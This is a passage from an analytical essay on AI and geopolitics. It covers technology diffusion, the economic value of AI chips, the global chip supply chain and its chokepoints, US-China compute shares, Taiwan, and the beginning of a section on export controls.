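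In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that weapons have become so complex that a rival can no longer easily copy them, even with stolen plans. After Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany needed only three years to put a comparable ship into service. A modern stealth fighter combines special materials, sensors, engines and millions of lines of software, and much of the knowledge of how to make them work together exists only in its engineers' experience. Gilli and Gilli pointed to China's J-20 fighter, whose designers struggled for years to get a good enough engine.

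China has since built at least 200 J-20s and fitted many with Chinese engines. This suggests that the difficulty of copying is more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it, though it does not prove that the J-20 equals its American rivals.

For AI, their argument implies that a rival could not easily copy a military system that connects models to sensors, weapons and trained crews. The model itself would be easier to copy because it is a file of numbers. A thief who copied the whole file would have a working model without needing to know how its makers trained it, but would still need chips to run it and armed forces able to use it.

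### Spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), examined an earlier step, economic growth. He argued that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, one that improves many sectors, more widely than its rivals do. This differs from a common view that a country rises by inventing and dominating the most advanced new industry. Spreading a technology widely takes decades and a large number of ordinary engineers and technicians.

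| Period | Leader in a prominent new industry | Technology that spread widely | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain, in cotton textiles | Machinery made of iron | Britain became the leading economy |
| 1870–1914 | Germany, in synthetic dyes | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain |
| 1960–2000 | Japan, in consumer electronics and memory chips | Computers | The United States kept its lead |

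Britain's rise fits both views, since it led in cotton as well as in machinery. To argue his case for this period, Ding compares Britain with France, which had excellent scientists but fewer mechanics who could build and repair machines. The second period is better evidence for him. Germany dominated the world market for dyes, but American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and American manufacturers used machine tools to make products ranging from sewing machines to bicycles. Japan's failure to overtake the United States has other possible explanations, including the financial crash of the early 1990s.

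Under Ding's theory, the country whose hospitals, farms and factories learned to use good AI models soonest would gain the most from AI, even if another country trained the best model.

### What electricity did for armed forces

Ding and Dafoe extended the idea to military power, using electricity as their case. Electricity changed factories slowly. Dynamos for industrial use appeared in the 1870s, but factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. To gain more, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the factory to suit. Electric motors' share of American manufacturing horsepower rose from under 5 per cent in 1899 to 55 per cent in 1919, and the full gain in productivity came only in the 1920s.

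Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, radio and the control of guns. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns together from a single trigger. Some uses took decades to develop. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Radar, which relies on reflected radio waves, became important only in the Second World War.

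Few people foresaw any of this. Writers in the 1890s expected electric rays that would destroy armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices and promoted the use of electricity at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Electricity also helped armed forces indirectly, by letting factories make more weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the war's end British factories were producing 30,000 a year.

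Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russian forces were the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, against Japan in 1904, but they could not exploit electricity as fully as Britain's forces did because Russia's electrical industry was weak. Russia's electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Submarines, a much narrower technology, spread faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

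One technology is weak evidence for a general law. Russia lagged behind Britain in many ways besides electricity, and a navy can buy submarines abroad but cannot buy a large national workforce of electricians. A strong civilian base also did not guarantee victory. German factories adopted electric power about as fast as American ones, yet Germany lost both world wars.

Their theory predicts that AI's military effects will be slow and unexpected, and will favour the countries with the strongest civilian AI industries. It gives little support to the idea that a rising power could use AI to overtake the United States within a few years. AI could spread faster than electricity did, because most offices already have the computers and networks needed to use it, and because AI systems can help adapt software to new tasks. But armed forces also have reasons for delay that faster software would not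 by itself remove. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make full use of it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

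## Do AI chips make a country richer, and by how much?

Electricity gave factory workers better machines, but factories still needed workers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI could do the work itself, "effectively turning capital into labor", and that chips may therefore become the currency of economic power. If they are right, a country with many chips could outproduce a more populous country that has few.

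Chips could well supply a great deal of labour. It is less clear that this labour would make a country much richer.

### From chips to workers

In economics, capital means the equipment and buildings people use to produce things. A country can add to it within a year or two, but extra equipment is little use without people to work it. A building firm with one driver gains almost nothing from a second digger, and the country needs about twenty years to raise and train another driver. If the firm could buy software that drove the digger, it could expand with money alone.

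Since a trained model is easy to copy, the labour it supplies depends mainly on how many chips there are to run the copies. Suppose that a country runs one million AI chips, that each produces 1,000 tokens a second, and that an AI system has to produce 100 tokens a second to do as much as one person. All three numbers are assumptions. The chips then supply

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000 worker-equivalents.

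That is about 6 per cent of the American labour force. Chips can also run 24 hours a day, so with enough work they would match thirty million people working eight-hour shifts.

The number of chips is the easiest of the three to check. Their speed depends heavily on the job. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could together run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, or roughly 150 to 5,900 per chip. The low figure is for requests with a very long text, such as a big program that an AI agent has to repair, because the chip then has to fetch stored results for the whole text from its memory for each new token.

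Estimates of how many tokens match one worker also vary widely. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses two methods. The first starts from the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day (8 a second). The second starts from software tasks that take a person an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on such a task, or 28 to 278 for each second the person would take. A million chips would match about half a million workers at the slowest chip speed and highest token count, and about 700 million at the fastest speed and lowest count.

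The number of tokens per worker is the least certain of the three assumptions, although the range for chip speed is just as wide. Engineers can measure how fast a chip runs a given model on a given kind of request, but nobody has a standard way to convert a day's work by a lawyer or an accountant into tokens, and the number changes with the task. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also identifies the tokens needed per unit of useful work as the poorly measured variable.

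The conversion also applies only to work that the AI can do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, but warned that this did not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. Progress since then has not removed that limit. In a test from November 2026, listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it sets for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

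A count of chips also goes out of date quickly. By Epoch AI's measures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) proposes what may be a better measure, "National Inference Compute", which is the rate at which a country can keep delivering tokens of a given quality.

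### Why output need not grow in step

Even if AI could draw up plans for a million houses in an afternoon, the country would still need builders to lay the bricks. How much the extra plans are worth depends on how easily they can make up for a shortage of builders, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution between the two.

The elasticity of substitution between two inputs is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio in which they use them when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. It is high for butter and margarine, because a cook can use one in place of the other, and close to zero for tyres and steering wheels, because a car needs both. If the elasticity is 0.5 and one input becomes 10 per cent cheaper, buyers use only about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. If the elasticity is 1, the shares stay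 the same.

Take an economy with two equally important tasks, one that AI can do and one that only people can do. If *A* and *B* are the amounts of each and σ is the elasticity, economists commonly write output as

*Y* = (½*A*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*B*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to *Y* = 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*). As σ approaches 1, it approaches the square root of *A* × *B*. The table starts with one unit of each task, which gives an output of 1, and increases only the amount of the task that AI does.

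| Amount of the AI task | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI only doubles output, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in chips, so a second tenfold increase would add very little. At an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase multiplies output by ten, and adding more chips continues to raise output.

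The doubling assumes that nobody changes jobs. If half the workforce used to do the task that AI has taken over, and they all move to the other task and do it equally well, *B* doubles and output rises to 4 instead of 2. Retraining people could therefore multiply output by as much as the unlimited AI did.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn this reasoning into a formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5 infinitely productive software would add only about 2 per cent to GDP. They also apply the formula to a third of the economy, as a rough stand-in for all the work people do at a computer. Infinite productivity there raises output by less than a fifth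 if σ is 0.3, raises it by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75.

So a great deal depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour across whole industries mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat those values as an upper limit for single tasks. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, as one would expect with an elasticity below 1. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

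This evidence comes from machines that could not make that decision. An AI able to make it would also take over the human task, and the shortage would disappear. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), economists take such bottlenecks seriously, which is largely why they expect much less growth than AI researchers do. Both sides can accept the arithmetic in the table but differ over how many tasks will still need people in ten or thirty years.

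### What the growth models predict

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, links investment in chips to GDP. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and algorithms, which together determine "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute for training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more for inference puts more digital workers on each of those tasks. Output rises, and part of it is invested in more chips, so growth can accelerate. Pruet and colleagues cite an Epoch AI modelling result in which world productivity doubles in three years if human-level AI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far.

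*GATE* includes some bottlenecks, such as limits on energy and the cost of expanding factories quickly, but it leaves out shortages of training data, and its list of tasks never changes. In its basic version, a benevolent planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest. Real investors don't know how much the next generation of chips will earn, and adding that uncertainty to the model should slow investment. *GATE* also treats the world as a single economy, so it cannot show whether a country with twice as many chips as its rival would pull ahead.

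In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh asked whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. If there is, machines eventually learn to do all of it. Output then grows as fast as people can build machines, while wages collapse. If some human work is always too hard for machines, wages can keep rising.

Jones and Tonetti project their model forward under two assumptions. If machines across the economy keep improving at the pace they have kept in American business since 1950, growth rises slowly, from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and by 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite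 income is impossible, so at that point the model no longer describes a real economy. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines took over in the past.

The fast scenario starts with economic growth of 4.2 per cent a year. US growth was well below that in 2025, even with the AI boom.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) predicts a far smaller gain, roughly 0.7 per cent over ten years. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to use it for 23 per cent of those within the decade, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He then multiplied that share by a cost saving of about 14 per cent. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Acemoglu took his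 cost savings from early experiments in which chatbots helped people with their work. Agents that finish whole tasks alone could raise both the share of tasks and the saving on each, so his estimate now looks too low, though his method still works with new numbers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished progress in AI models from the building of useful products, and both from the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Hospitals and banks adopt new tools cautiously because mistakes can do serious harm. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, extra chips would do little to speed up growth, because people, rules and habits cause the delay. Their argument is weakest for software companies, which can change their methods in weeks.

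### What has happened so far

AI has already added to American growth, but mainly through construction. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 per cent of the total. A data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it. The estimate somewhat overstates AI's contribution if it doesn't subtract imports such as foreign-made servers, which GDP excludes.

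Firms' use of AI has grown more slowly than investment in it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. When the Bureau later widened the question to include any business function, about 18 per cent said they used AI. Most American firms are very small, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is higher.

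In a 2025 survey of mostly larger organisations by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88 per cent used AI regularly in at least one part of the business. Only 39 per cent reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put the effect at under 5 per cent. These are managers' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

Studies of individual workers find larger gains in some jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents. Those with an AI assistant solved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and novices gained most. In early 2025 METR, which tests AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. AI tools made them 19 per cent slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Programming tools have improved so much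 since then that the result is weak evidence about today's, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

Productivity gains on a task can also fail to improve a firm's financial results. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that chatbots saved users about 3 per cent of their working time on average but had no measurable effect on pay or hours. Time saved on one step may be lost waiting for the next, as when an assistant writes letters faster but still has to wait for the manager to sign them.

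Comparable figures for China are hard to find. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 37 per cent of the population. In an American survey that August, 55 per cent of adults aged 18 to 64 said they had used it. The Chinese percentage includes children and the very old, so the real difference is smaller than it looks, and neither number shows how much of the use was for work. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but what that means depends heavily on how officials define penetration. Ding argues that a country gains most by spreading a technology widely, but without a common survey of firms, it is unclear whether China or the United States is ahead in doing so.

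In early 2026, Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had over five million AI processors, which could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. Writing for a company that sells AI, they concluded that this output had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because AI was not capable enough or because people had not found the right ways to use it.

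### Who keeps the gains

Nvidia's profits show how badly companies want its chips, but not how much the chips add to the economy. If an American company pays Nvidia 30,000 dollars for a chip, most of that money moves from one American firm to another. The country becomes richer when the chip produces something worth more than the chip cost to make and run. Sellers can also earn little while everyone else gains. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948. Customers got the rest because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell.

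Which country those customers are in matters for rivalry between states. If an American company charges a German insurer $1 million a year for an AI service that saves it $5 million, Germany gains $4 million and the United States gains at most $1 million, less the cost of electricity and of chips made in Taiwan. If a second company offers the same service for half the price, Germany's gain rises to $4.5 million. If a Chinese company publishes an equally good model for anyone to download, the insurer pays only for computing power. A supplier without competitors could charge nearly the full $5 million.

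A country can also use AI without owning the chips, because its firms can rent computing power abroad. If computing power is plentiful and many companies sell it, a country with few chips may gain nearly as much from AI as one with many. It makes sense to call chips a currency mainly when they are scarce. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing roughly tenfold, though it called its estimates highly uncertain. In a lasting shortage, chip owners could charge far more, and a government could insist that domestic firms get the chips first.

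## Who makes AI chips, and who has them?

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the shortage of AI chips to limited production, because new factories take years to build. A government that wants its own firms served first needs some leverage over the suppliers, and no government has it over all of them.

### From design to data centre

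The table lists the steps in making and deploying a leading AI chip, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, from design to data center. A step is a chokepoint if so few suppliers control it that one state can cut others off.

| Step | Main companies | States that could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, Germany, United States |
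| Other factory equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Wafers, chemicals, gases and minerals | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR and many others | Japan, China, Qatar |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, or China by blockading it |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, or China by blockading it |
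| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States |
| Data centre and electricity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | The host state |

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain far more finely, into 137 positions that a country can hold.

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. In each machine, a German laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, making them emit this light, and German mirrors focus it. Because the light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, the US government has a say in where ASML can sell the machines.

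The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. It then mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base. It does this step, called advanced packaging, mostly in Taiwan.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. To produce a token, the processor has to read all the parameters that the model uses for it. If they take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, the processor can read them 80 times a second. With memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, it manages 16. (One reading can serve many users at once, so total output is higher than this, but slow memory still leaves a fast processor idle.)

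Shortages of very cheap inputs can also disrupt chip production. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) estimates that a $5 billion industry of special gases and chemicals supports a chip industry worth $1 trillion. A factory that runs out of one gas cannot use more of another instead, so a supplier with a tiny share of the revenue can halt production. Qatar, for instance, produces roughly a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz.

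China's strongest position is in minerals. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its germanium and tungsten. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, writes that China supplies over 5 per cent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has some 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. The 90 per cent must be a share of refining, since China has about half of the world's known reserves. Other countries could therefore build their own refineries, but that would take years.

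A country that can no longer buy AI chips can keep using the ones it has, so an embargo on chips works more slowly than one on oil. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the total stock of computing power will grow at about the same rate. If two countries start with equal stocks, and one can buy no more chips while the other's stock grows at that rate, the first will have 40 per cent (1/2.5) of its rival's computing power after one year and 16 per cent after two.

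### Where the chips are

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the US share of the compute added since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI bases these figures on customs records of where chips and servers went and on estimates of domestic production.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gave the United States about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance and China 15. Pilz and colleagues counted only the supercomputers they could identify, which they thought made up 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total performance, so their figures do not show that China's share fell by a third in eighteen months. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used similar data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so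 little about its computing infrastructure.

Smuggling is the largest known uncertainty in estimates of China's compute. Analysts count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be a third of China's compute and about 3 per cent of the world's.

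These proportions imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in a world total of very roughly 20 million. China's share would be about 8 per cent using the low estimate of smuggling and nearly 15 per cent using the high one. Part of the evidence of smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

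The location of AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them, because companies can rent chips in other countries. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, those chips count towards Malaysia's total, not China's.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns the most, about a quarter of the total, and that chips of Google's own design provide three-quarters of that share. These estimates combine Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers with analysts' guesses and the companies' investment figures. Owners rent out much of their capacity, and OpenAI and Anthropic have long relied on computing power that belongs to others. The US government owns very little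 AI compute, so its power over these chips depends on law and contracts with companies.

### What China makes itself

Huawei has nearly caught up with Nvidia in the number of AI chips sold in China. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, planned to deliver about 500,000 in all of 2026.

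Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China, and its best chips are several times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei said its Ascend 950PR would perform one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second. The figures for Nvidia's B200, which came out more than a year earlier, are about 4.5 quadrillion operations and 8 terabytes a second.

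The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, found that China still trails in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and software, according to Stan's *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (2026). The commission called the resulting gap in compute "substantial" and attributed it largely to American export controls. The software is CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Developers have written for it since 2007, and many would have to rework their programs to use another company's chips.

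SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce flaws, which AI chips are especially likely to contain because they are so large. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors of 8 square centimetres. If flaws fall at random with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of processors without any is e^(−8*D*). At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, 45 per cent of processors are flawless, or 27 per wafer, but at 0.3 the share falls to 9 per cent, or about 5 per wafer.

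Both flaw rates are invented, and designers can salvage many damaged processors by switching off the faulty parts. Still, Bloomberg reported that only about a fifth of Cambricon's most advanced processors worked. Huawei avoided the problem for a time by using intermediaries to order its processors from TSMC. Officials told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Huawei had obtained more than two million this way.

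Memory may be the harder limit on China's AI chip production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory, has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei ships its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory.

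Such forecasts could easily prove wrong. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The machine generated the required light but had not yet made a working chip, which people close to the project thought was realistic by 2030.

### Electricity

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls hardware the clearest American advantage and energy China's "expanding edge". China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and the United States generated about 4,400. China's output grew by about 600 terawatt-hours that year, more than three times what all American data centres used.

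A million H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 1.4 gigawatts. Running all year, they would use 12 terawatt-hours, which is 0.3 per cent of American electricity generation and 0.1 per cent of Chinese generation. Both countries have enough electricity for this, but the United States has difficulty getting a gigawatt to one site quickly, because grid connections can take years and gas turbine manufacturers have long waiting lists.

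Abundant power lets China use less efficient chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips outperformed Nvidia's rack of 72 but used 2.3 times as much electricity per operation. But power cannot make up for chips that China doesn't have. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

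### Independence that depends on others

Waltz expected states that rely on themselves to try to control whatever they depend on, or to depend on it less. China and the United States are both trying to do this. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China is pursuing a "full-stack" approach, from chips upward. The United States is paying companies to build factories at home. But the American Enterprise Institute considers self-sufficiency in chips "not realistic" even for the United States, and recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers that factories have tested in advance.

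Self-help in AI means choosing whom to depend on. The United States depends mostly on Taiwan, which it protects informally, and on its treaty allies South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China depends on many of the same suppliers, but they have sided with the United States. This gives the United States a large advantage that does not come from American industry alone, and Washington could lose some of that advantage if it treated its allies badly enough.

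It is also hard to know in advance who holds power over a step in chip production. Liu and Turobov distinguish the state where a company has its headquarters from the state where its factories stand, and warn that neither connection alone gives a government control. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China then blocked exports from the plant in Dongguan that packages most of these chips. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

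### Does Taiwan's industry protect it?

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, but it imports over 95 per cent of its energy and holds less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could stop the chip factories without damaging them. Gertz writes in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* that the US-China commission saw China's forces making steady progress towards being ready to invade in 2027. Being ready would not mean that China had decided to attack.

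In 2001 the journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". He argued that a war would cut China off from chips its own factories need, and would give other countries a strong reason to defend the island. The first claim has some support. Epoch AI traced chips through tables of what industries buy from each other, and found China 2.7 times as exposed to a supply disruption as the United States.

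Some critics reply that Taiwan's chip factories give China a reason to invade. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy them if China invaded, so that China would have less to gain. But China would gain little even from capturing them intact, because TSMC could not run them for long without ASML's engineers, Japanese chemicals and American software.

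The factories could also invite attack because they supply the United States with leading AI chips. The figure of 2.7 covers the whole economy, including chips for phones and cars. For leading AI chips the position is reversed, because China can legally buy few of them and the United States relies on them. A Chinese government that feared a decisive American lead in AI might therefore accept heavy losses to stop the supply. Doing so now would serve China badly, because the United States would keep the chips it has, which have about seven times the total computing power of China's. At this year's output, Huawei would need decades to make up the difference, though the American chips would wear out well before then. China would be more tempted to attack if it learned to make good chips in large numbers while the United States still relied on Taiwan.

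Chips cannot fully explain either China's restraint towards Taiwan or America's protection of it. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was nine years old and far from being the leading chipmaker.

### Moving production to the United States

TSMC has pledged $165 billion for factories and packaging plants in Arizona. The first factory began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia celebrated the first Blackwell wafer made there. TSMC still had to send these wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to open a plant nearby in 2028, and SK Hynix plans to start packaging memory in Indiana the same year.

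TSMC has said that about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona. After a trade agreement in January 2026, the US commerce secretary spoke of moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice-premier called impossible. Many Taiwanese fear that each new factory in America weakens the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. For the United States, each one reduces a dangerous dependence on Taiwan, although the Arizona factories will still need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

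### What states with few chips can do

Most states have no prospect of making leading AI chips, so their easiest choice is to align with a supplier. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition for secure chip and AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea and other partners. Members can hope for better access, but the supplier sets the terms and can change them. In January 2025, for example, the United States published a rule that would have limited chip sales even to Poland, a NATO ally, and withdrew it four months later.

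A state with cheap power and land can host data centres. The United Arab Emirates is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies and plans to expand it to five gigawatts. The host gains investment and can bargain for a share of the capacity. It could also seize the chips in a dispute, but it would get no replacements, and the ones it had would soon be outdated. War is another risk. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Gulf could disrupt investment there.

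Some smaller states hold a chokepoint, but using it encourages customers to find a way around it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers bought almost entirely from Japanese companies. South Korea paid its own firms to develop substitutes and found other suppliers, and its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride dropped sharply. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. A chokepoint is probably worth more if it is not used and remains an unspoken reason for others to stay on good terms.

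Building a national industry is the most expensive option. The European Union set out to make 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030, but its own auditors expected it to reach only 11.7 per cent. A cheaper option is to build models on imported chips, as Switzerland did with Apertus, a public language model released in 2025 and trained on Nvidia hardware. A state might do better to master one step of chipmaking that others cannot easily copy, as the Netherlands did with extreme ultraviolet lithography, but ASML and its partners worked on that technology for about two decades before chips made with it went on sale.

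## Do export controls on AI chips make a state more secure?

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before supplying goods, software or technology to certain buyers or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep its best AI chips away from China. The controls have almost certainly left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. It is much less clear whether they have made the United States safer, because Chinese companies have found other ways to get computing power and the Chinese government has responded with controls of its own.

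### How trade becomes a weapon

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why some states can use trade to coerce others. International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out, which they called the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

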